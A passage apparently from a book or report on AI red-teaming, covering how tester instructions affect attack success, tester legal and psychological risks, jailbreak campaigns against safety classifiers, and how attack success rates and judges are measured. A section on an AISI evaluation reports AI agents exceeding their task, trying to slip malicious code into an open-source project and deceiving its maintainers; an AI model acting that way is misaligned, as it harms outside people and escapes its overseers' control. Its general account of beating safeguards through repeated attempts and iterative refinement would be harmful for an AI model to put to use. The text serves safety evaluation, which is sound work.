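Michael Feffer, who led the 2024 review of red-teaming exercises discussed earlier, has since tried to measure the effect of the instructions given to testers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Some concern the text, such as its length and whether it defines harm. Others concern the exercise, such as the testers' expertise, what they are forbidden to do and how long they have, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Anthropic's crowdworkers were told to "make the AI behave badly", while other exercises gave testers a list of harms and criteria for recognising each one.

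The experiment started from five real sets of instructions for human testers, written by Anthropic, Meta, AISI, the Korean university KAIST and the security company Gray Swan. A language model rewrote each set to target harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the target was physical harm in general at the broadest level, loss of life at the next, and instructions for making a particular toxin at the most specific. This produced 45 instruction sets (5 × 3 × 3).

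A second copy of the same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then acted as the attacker. It wrote 100 attack prompts for each of the 45 instruction sets and refined them with a standard automated method. The team used the prompts against five models with downloadable weights, and 20,812 of the 22,500 attacks gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the replies out of 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success, so the figures also depend on that model's scoring errors.

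| What varied in the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the target harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Only psychological harm followed the pattern in the first row, where broad and very specific instructions both succeeded more often than those in between (20.7%, 16.0% and 22.7%), so that row is not a good general guide to how specific instructions should be. For the other two kinds of harm, success fell with each increase in detail, from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. On GLM-5.2, one of the better-guarded models, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and about 5% with either of the more detailed versions.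 Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggered refusals, while broader prompts avoided them.

Another possible reason is that an attacker told to look for "physical harm" can succeed with something much milder than a recipe for a toxin, and both count equally toward the success rate. A team testing safeguards against weapons therefore shouldn't make its instructions vaguer just to get a higher success rate.

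The success rate was about 1.5 times as high with examples as without. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a definition may trigger a refusal. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on the kind of harm and the level of detail, which the team varied deliberately. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which differ in other ways that could explain the result. The effect of length is also hard to isolate, because long instructions did slightly better than short ones in the raw figures but worse once the analysis adjusted for other differences.

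The authors conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test. In their statistical analysis, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to roughly 20% and 21% respectively. The conclusion may not hold for a wider range of models, since two of the five tested were versions of the same small one. The analysis also explained only about 10% of the variation in results. However, the main patterns appeared again both when a frontier model was used as the attacker and when it was used as the target.

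The attackers in this study were models rather than people, who can get bored, ignore some of the instructions or ask the organiser to explain them. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace research with human participants. Their results are best treated as direct evidence about automated red teaming and as a hypothesis about red teaming by people.

They recommend publishing the instructions with the results. If the exact words could help an attacker, developers can at least describe the instructions using the thirteen dimensions. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a low attack success rate for some harm means that the model resisted or that nobody told the testers to test for it.

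### Who pays, who may publish and who has legal protection

Feffer and colleagues wanted to include more closed models. They asked several companies for permission to attack them, got no response, and left those models out. Google supported the study, employs four of its authors, and makes the model that judged the attacks. This shows how much even university researchers can depend on the companies whose industry they study, though it is no reason to dismiss the findings.

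Testers who work for a developer depend on it more directly. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) describes OpenAI's network of outside red teamers. OpenAI vets the applicants, commissions the work and decides who does what, and some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access could give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. A tester who hopes to be invited back has some reason to avoid embarrassing the company, even if nobody asks them to hold back.

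Government institutes need a developer's cooperation, though not its money. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives the purposes of its work as informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers strengthen their systems. An institute that has spent months improving a company's safeguards may find it awkward to criticise them afterwards. AISI has still published some unflattering results. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

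Other government testing may stay private. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* describes a US framework under which the government asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The White House doesn't plan to publish the details. Semafor's columnist defends this, arguing that the government may want to keep what it learns about cyber capabilities to itself. But without the details, the public can't judge how thorough the tests are.

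Confidentiality can be justified, because publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it could help real attackers. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks researchers to give it notice before revealing a vulnerability. The company says that they have a right to publish and that it only wants to coordinate the timing. Hiding who did the testing has a less obvious security purpose, yet *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors.

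Researchers who test a product without an invitation avoid these ties but take on legal risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes how terms of service left researchers unsure which tests were allowed, and how companies could close the accounts of those who broke the rules. Downloadable models such as Meta's Llama were popular with researchers partly because nobody could cut off their access. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

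US law only partly protects testers. In 2022, the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, told Johnson that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For instance, someone who gets a chatbot to produce racist abuse may not have broken into anything, so it is unclear whether the work counts as security research.

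In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard agreement under which companies promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. Adoption is voluntary, so the agreement protects only researchers who test the systems of companies that sign up. Researchers who use AI to test other software also lack protection in proposed state laws. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on frontier AI and found no safe harbour for such work in any of them.

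### What the work does to testers

Red teamers can spend hours coaxing a model into describing abuse, and then have to read the result closely enough to grade it. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) compare this with content moderation, but note that red teamers, unlike moderators, help to create the material they review. They may have to adopt the language of a white supremacist, for example, to find out whether a model will produce racist propaganda.

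Red teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. To help explain how a conversation with a machine could do this, Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner and showed signs of stress, even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker but still present when they communicated with her only by text.

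Nobody knows how often red teaming seriously harms the people who do it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the question, with mixed results. In interviews for *AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful AI content, some red teamers felt worse about themselves the better they did their job. By contrast, Ganguli and colleagues found that the people reviewing attacks for Anthropic's 2022 study generally enjoyed it, and one called the tasks "so fun". Anthropic paid these reviewers for their time, because strict quotas add stress, encouraged them to alternate with less upsetting tasks and surveyed their well-being. This result may not apply to someone who spends every working day on content about child abuse or torture.

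Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support for testers. Pendse and colleagues go further and treat psychological harm as an ordinary workplace hazard that the employer is responsible for reducing. Many red teamers are not full-time employees and may have no health benefits through the company. Confidentiality rules can also stop them from talking about what they saw, so an organiser should at least tell testers whom they may talk to.

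Some measures that protect testers also affect the test. One participant in the *AURA* study preferred working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have invented them. But testers who only run prepared prompts will find fewer new attacks. Automation spares people from writing attacks, though somebody still has to check the output. Feffer and colleagues used models for every attack and for the scoring, but still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results.

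## Trying to break the safeguards

Once testers have their access and instructions, they start looking for a jailbreak. Most of the work is making small changes to attacks that nearly succeeded, since a single clever prompt rarely produces a good jailbreak. The work continues after the developer has fixed the weakness, because someone has to attack the fixed version too.

### One campaign from start to finish

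Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot's safeguards would stop the novice biological attacker described earlier. This example is invented, but the evidence cited in it is real. The tester has ten questions that such an attacker might ask. Ideally, the answers resemble dangerous information without being dangerous, so the test doesn't create a hazard.

The tester first asks the questions without any disguise. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, even in categories where their safeguards blocked other requests. The tester then tries attacks that are already public, since a real attacker would probably start there. In this example, the chatbot refuses nearly everything, though one attempt gets a vague but relevant answer to the third question.

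After that partial success, the tester changes one part of the attempt at a time to find out what made the difference. A person working by hand can notice something odd in a reply and guess at the cause. In a multi-turn attack, the tester works towards the goal over a whole conversation and adjusts to each reply. In an automated search, software produces many variations, scores the results and builds on the best ones. Testers can combine these methods. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that some people attacking Anthropic's system used other language models to help develop their attacks.

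After some hours, the chatbot gives a long, confident answer to the third question. The tester must then check whether it is accurate, because a jailbreak can make a model less competent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this by giving Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. A novice might not notice that about two in three answers were wrong. Other jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less. AISI says the prohibited information it extracts with its own jailbreaks is almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide. The tester therefore needs an expert to check the answer, or a version of the model without safeguards to compare it with.

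The tester then tries the same method on the other nine questions. If it works on only one, the weakness may have more to do with that question than with the safeguards in general. In Anthropic's 2025 public contest, one participant got answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic considered the method only borderline universal. The participant had to make substantial changes for some questions and give the model parts of the last answer, and someone who can supply part of an answer needs less help than a novice does.

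The report to the developer should include the full conversations, so that staff can reproduce the attack, and indicate how serious it is. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks of its cyber safeguards. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. The same jailbreak can therefore become less serious over time. One that led a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today it would get the lowest rating, because every security scanner detects that flaw.

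Finally, the developer changes the safeguards and the tester attacks again. The tester should try variations on the old attack, since the developer may have blocked particular wording without fixing the underlying weakness. The tester should also send harmless requests to check whether the system now refuses more of everything. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless cyber requests that are close to harmful ones. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

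In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder. The public therefore doesn't know whether a similar attack would work on the released version.

### Why a universal jailbreak matters more than one bad answer

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) contrasts a universal jailbreak with a model saying something toxic once. Sharma and colleagues explain that the difference matters for people without expertise, who need reliable information because they can't spot errors themselves. They also need detailed, specific help with nearly every step where they would otherwise get stuck. A universal jailbreak provides all of this, so it effectively turns a guarded model into an unguarded one.

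The more steps an attacker needs help with, the less likely they are to get help with all of them. Suppose a project has ten steps, the attacker needs a detailed answer at each, and the chance of getting each answer is independent of the others. If that chance is 95%, the attacker has about a 60% chance of getting all ten answers (0.95¹⁰). Lowering the chance for each answer to 60% reduces the chance of getting all ten to about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰).

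Sharma and colleagues use a more elaborate model of this type that also allows for partial answers. They chose 60% because their most successful tester answered six questions out of ten. They stress that the model is only illustrative, and it probably makes the safeguards look better than they are, because a real attacker could retry a failed step or find the missing answer elsewhere.

A single answer can still be very serious, especially in cybersecurity. Anthropic's draft scale lets staff raise a jailbreak's rating because of one severe output, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software, which may be all an attacker needs.

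### How long it takes an expert

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It has published three comparisons:

| What differed | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Release date: two leading models released six months apart, both tested for biological misuse | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Type of harm: one model | About 10 minutes for other harms | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
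| Developer: recent models, tested for biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The table shows that some developers had made attacks much harder. But by the time AISI published its trends report in December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

Greater intelligence doesn't seem to explain the improvement. AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Both Davies and the trends report attribute most of the progress to developers' investment in defences such as classifiers. Because developers concentrate this investment on a few harms, a model can be hard to jailbreak for biology, as its system card says, and still produce toxic replies that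 people post on social media. Models whose weights users can download and alter have improved much less.

Figures from 2026 don't suggest the problem has gone away. AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 concerned cyber misuse, so they aren't directly comparable with the biological figures. Penligent, a security vendor, says OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of AISI's testing before launch, some of them developed within hours. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reports that someone bypassed the model's cyber restrictions within days of its release. That is calendar time, so we can't tell from it how many hours of work the bypass took.

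Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric", with good reason. A few hours' difference between two tests may be due to luck or to which expert did the work. Experts also improve with practice, so if AISI's team is better than it was a year ago, seven hours now may indicate stronger safeguards than seven hours did then. The time also depends on the testers' access. Timing stops at the first success, so the figure doesn't show how many other jailbreaks exist.

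The biggest problem is that AISI's two times measure very different tasks. The 10-minute result came from applying a weakness that was already public, while the 7-hour result required AISI's experts to invent a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to invent one. The 7 hours are best understood as the time the first attacker needs, because a novice might need only minutes if the inventor published the method before the developer fixed the weakness.

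### What happened when Anthropic invited people to attack its classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually full results for a safeguard it calls constitutional classifiers. Staff write a list of rules, the "constitution", about what the model may and may not help with. A language model uses the rules to write many harmless and harmful examples, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. In the original design, one classifier checked the user's request. Another checked the reply as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

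Sharma and colleagues recruited people through HackerOne for a closed round of testing. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, and estimate that 183 took an active part. Over two months, the testers tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of a typical answer from an unguarded model. Testers knew how the system was designed, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

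The team estimated from usage logs and a survey that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is near the bottom of that range, but the researchers warn that testers may have overstated their hours in the survey.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five answers, and the best tester got six across all their reports. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions, as only four reports had an answer to the hardest question and more than 30 had an answer to the easiest.

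One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let testers see up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the classifiers, which is fair when testing only the classifiers. But a test of the whole product should count it, because a real attacker wouldn't care which component had failed.

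A more important qualification is that this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, a rate Sharma and colleagues acknowledge was impractical. Jailbreaks are much harder to find in a system that refuses so many requests.

They then built a version for everyday use. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so the extra refusals mainly affect people with legitimate reasons to ask about it. In an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This test gives good evidence about known types of attack, but the people in the closed round had no chance to adapt their attacks to this version.

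Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public round that followed in February. For a week, anyone could attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and had more than 300,000 chat interactions with it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, another had the borderline method described above, and Anthropic decided that the other two methods weren't universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

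If the contest had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic could have reported two large tests without a universal jailbreak. The prizes may also have affected the timing, since Anthropic announced them only on the third day.

Anthropic argues that the contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate people who kept triggering them and fix the weaknesses those people found. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker can also spend more than a week trying.

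Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design further and found two general weaknesses, so they had a classifier judge each reply together with the request that led to it. This was harder to beat but cost more to run, so they built a cheaper version that sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The final version, which they tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5, also uses signals from inside the model. HackerOne helped run the tests, which used eight questions. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and universal if it answered all eight to that standard.

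| System | Attack requests | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, universal | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Reply judged together with request | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak of the older design. The one universal jailbreak of the second system took 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found only one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours.

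Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result accurately reflected what its participants could do, but it did not show how much the system could withstand.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe the final version as the most robust they tested, but this claim is based on very few jailbreaks. At the two-stage version's rate of failure, 198,000 attack requests would produce about 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, so finding one is only weak evidence of an improvement. The evidence that the final version runs efficiently is much stronger, since it needed less than a twentieth of the older design's computing power.

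The final version refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, which the paper compares with 0.38% in the 2025 study. But when the team rebuilt the older design for these tests, it refused only 0.073%, so the drop is much smaller on that comparison. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. An average over all traffic also doesn't show how often the system blocks a working biologist. AISI's automated technique, mentioned earlier, has since beaten even the best-defended systems.

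### When the test itself can cause harm

The tests described so far involve a model that only writes answers. An AI agent, which is a model that can use tools and carry out a task over many steps, can also affect people outside the test.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 cyber evaluation in which agents based on seven models had to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network. To find out how much the models could do, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

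In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, stopped them.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked.

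Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* presents the incident as part of a growing problem of control. AISI is more cautious. It had given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything, and the public can't use the models in that configuration. AISI also isn't sure how far the agents treated the situation as fictional. In some runs, a badly configured prompt wrongly implied that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope.

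These details explain only some of the behaviour. Agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it wasn't yet clear that models with safety training needed to be told.

Removing safeguards and giving an agent realistic access make a capability test more informative but also more dangerous. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

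AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding finer controls over what agents can reach, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, about the incident and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI is checking past evaluations for similar behaviour and plans to have METR, an independent evaluation organisation, review the incident. In October it published an update on its security changes and said some of the work was unfinished.

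Anthropic has reported four other incidents with a different cause. An outside partner had built cyber evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic used Claude to search 9.2 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, although Anthropic was checking its own records with its own model. Organisers could take the simpler precaution of testing before each run that the agent cannot reach the internet.

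## Scoring attacks and comparing results

Testers usually summarise the results of their attacks as an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that the attacks achieved. A person, a simple rule or another language model may judge whether an answer counts as a success. Two teams can test the same system and report very different rates because they allowed different numbers of attempts or used different judges.

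### What the rate counts

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually calculate the attack success rate as the share of goals met, although the name suggests the share of attacks that worked. A goal is a harmful request, such as asking for help with a phishing website. A tester may attack the same goal many times, and then needs a rule for deciding from all those attempts whether the goal was met.

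In this invented example, a tester tries four attacks on each of five goals:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | Worked | Worked | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Attack B | Failed | Failed | Worked | Failed | Failed |
| Attack C | Worked | Failed | Failed | Worked | Failed |
| Attack D | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Five of the 20 attempts worked, or 25%. But four of the five goals had at least one successful attack, so a tester who counts goals met would report 80%. A tester who counts only the most successful attack would report 40%.

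The 80% matters most when an attacker can keep trying different things and can recognise a good answer. The 40% is a better measure of how close the tester came to a universal jailbreak, though an attack picked because it did well on these five goals will probably do worse on new ones. The 25% depends heavily on which attacks the tester included. Leaving out attack D would raise it to 33% without any change to the system.

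Readers often can't tell which kind of figure a paper reports. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define the rate ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code. The label "Top-1" has meant the 80% kind of figure in one well-known paper and the 40% kind in another.

### Two conditions for a fair comparison

People mostly want these rates so they can compare two models, the same model before and after a fix, or two methods of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, use ideas from statistics and social science to work out when such comparisons make sense. They treat the rate from a test as an estimate of the broader probability that a certain kind of attack achieves a certain kind of goal. Anyone who says that one system is safer than another is comparing those underlying probabilities.

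They set two conditions for comparing rates. The underlying quantities must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must accurately measure its own quantity, which they call measurement validity.

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to illustrate the need for comparable quantities. Suppose 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the old one. These figures don't clearly show an improvement, because they cover different periods. Recruiting more patients wouldn't help, because the trial would still be comparing different things. Chouldechova and colleagues show that red teamers often make this mistake, though medical researchers would be unlikely to.

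A team's threat model has to specify what range of goals the test represents. If two tests differ in that range, in the attacker's resources, in what counts as success or in the instructions given to testers, their success rates may differ for reasons unrelated to the systems.

The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of harm. A model that fails on 60% of requests about adult content and 20% of requests about crime is not necessarily weaker on adult content, because the adult-content requests may have been milder. Chouldechova and colleagues say that current practice has no principled way of making requests about different harms equally difficult. The comparison makes sense if both sets of requests are representative samples of what people ask the deployed system. The rates then show how often the system gives bad answers to each type of harmful request in real use.

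### How extra attempts raise the rate

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. If a request succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If a request succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with ten attempts, 39% with 50, and 98% with 392 (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

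In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared two ways of attacking Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta. Their own method, generation exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The other, GCG, is a well-known method that searches for extra text to add to the request. Generation exploitation scored 89% and GCG 31%, so they concluded that their method was more effective.

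Generation exploitation got 392 answers per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG used 500 steps to improve its added text but then got only one answer. Generation exploitation's 89% is therefore roughly the chance that at least one of 392 answers succeeds, while GCG's 31% is the chance that a single answer does. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 chances, using text from different steps of its search. The published figures don't show whether generation exploitation would still have won.

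They also tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. With one attempt per request, the success rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings. With 49 attempts, it rose as the settings became more random.

An average success rate of 20% can describe very different situations. Suppose a tester has 100 requests, of which 20 always succeed and 80 never do. The share that succeed at least once is 20%, whether the tester tries each request once or 49 times. If each request instead has a 20% chance of success on every attempt, that share is still about 20% after one attempt at each, but almost 100% after 49. More random settings moved the model some way towards the second situation. Many requests that had practically no chance of success now had a small one, which is often enough for at least one of many attempts to succeed.

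Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than simply repeating a request. They took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that comparison. Chu and colleagues had reported a 31% success rate with a single attempt at each request. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% with 50 attempts at each request and the model set to produce very random responses. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% with roughly 50 attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

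The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the 160 requests were also harmless, which makes a high rate easier to reach. And Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how well repetition alone would work on a current system with classifiers. Still, the result is strong enough that anyone who claims to have invented a better jailbreak should show that it succeeds more often than sending the plain request the same number of times.

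A sophisticated attack can still be worth more than a simple one with the same score. If the developer bans accounts after a few suspicious requests, an attacker may not get 50 attempts. A novice who does get 50 answers may not be able to tell which one is right. The number of attempts in a test should match what the attacker in the threat model could make and check, and the team should publish that number with the success rate.

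### When the judge makes mistakes

Even if two tests allow the same attacks and the same number of attempts, their rates can differ because of the judge. A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly counts. With one attempt per goal, the rate the team should expect to see is:

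$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. With 100 goals for each system, it works out like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes the judge catches | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
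| Failures the judge wrongly counts | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Observed success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably worse only because the judge is more likely to score its answers as successful attacks. Even if a team correctly reports that its judge is 80% accurate, readers can't spot this problem from that figure.

If the team knows both error rates for each system, it can correct the result:

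$$\alpha = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For System A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 50%, and the same calculation gives 50% for System B. To estimate the error rates, the team can have qualified people label a random sample of each system's answers and compare their labels with the judge's. The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of those labels, and a small sample will give only a rough estimate.

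False positives matter most when attacks rarely work, as with a well-guarded system. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge catches nine of them but wrongly counts 5% of the failures as successes. It will report about 59 successes, of which about 50 are false, and the system will look nearly six times as vulnerable as it is. A person can remove the false positives by reading everything the judge flagged, but won't find the successes it missed.

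Repeated attempts increase the chance of a false positive. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 39% chance of accepting at least one of 50 failures. Some of the measured increase in success from repeated attempts may therefore be due to judging errors.

Judges' errors vary between real systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the models' ranking. Errors can also vary between attacks. Some add nonsense text that confuses the model, and a judge may mistake the confused reply for a harmful one.

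In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving eight judges the same answers. They used GCG to attack two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers by hand. The judges were a rule that looks for refusal phrases, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four sets of instructions.

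By the human labels, 4.2% of the attacks on Llama 2 and 5.0% of those on Llama 3 succeeded, a difference too small to mean anything. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The judges agreed on most answers because most were plain refusals. All eight rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher had labelled as successes, so they were least reliable on the answers that determined the result.

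Six of the eight judges put the two models within one percentage point of each other. The other two disagreed about which was weaker:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 labelled successes, mostly answers to requests for misinformation such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation, which scored each answer without considering the request, flagged 32 Llama 3 answers that look like refusals, mostly to requests about making bombs or other weapons. After Wan and colleagues allowed for the number of comparisons they made, the gap measured with the HarmBench classifier was not statistically significant, but the gap measured with OpenAI Moderation was. Statistical significance does not rule out a gap caused by a judge's repeated mistakes.

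Large differences held up better across judges. Wan and colleagues also tried an attack that alters a model's internal workings to suppress its refusals, and all eight judges rated it more successful than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A very large gap is therefore some evidence of which attack works better, even when the judge is mediocre, but a gap of three points is little evidence.

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no, so somebody has to choose a pass mark. One judge in this study rated answers from 1 to 5. With the same scores, the success rate was 4.6% when every answer that scored 3 or more counted as a success, and 1.3% when only those that scored 5 did. Another judge used a scale from 0 to 10, and its success rate hardly changed with the pass mark because it nearly always gave a score at one end of the scale or the other. A team can recalculate the success rate with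 different pass marks in minutes, since this doesn't need any new attacks.

The study is limited because one person did all the labelling, both models are old, and every request was in English. Wan and colleagues present the human labels as a reference point rather than the truth. The results show that the choice of judge can reverse a conclusion, but not how often this happens in published work.

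### Harmless requests and useless answers

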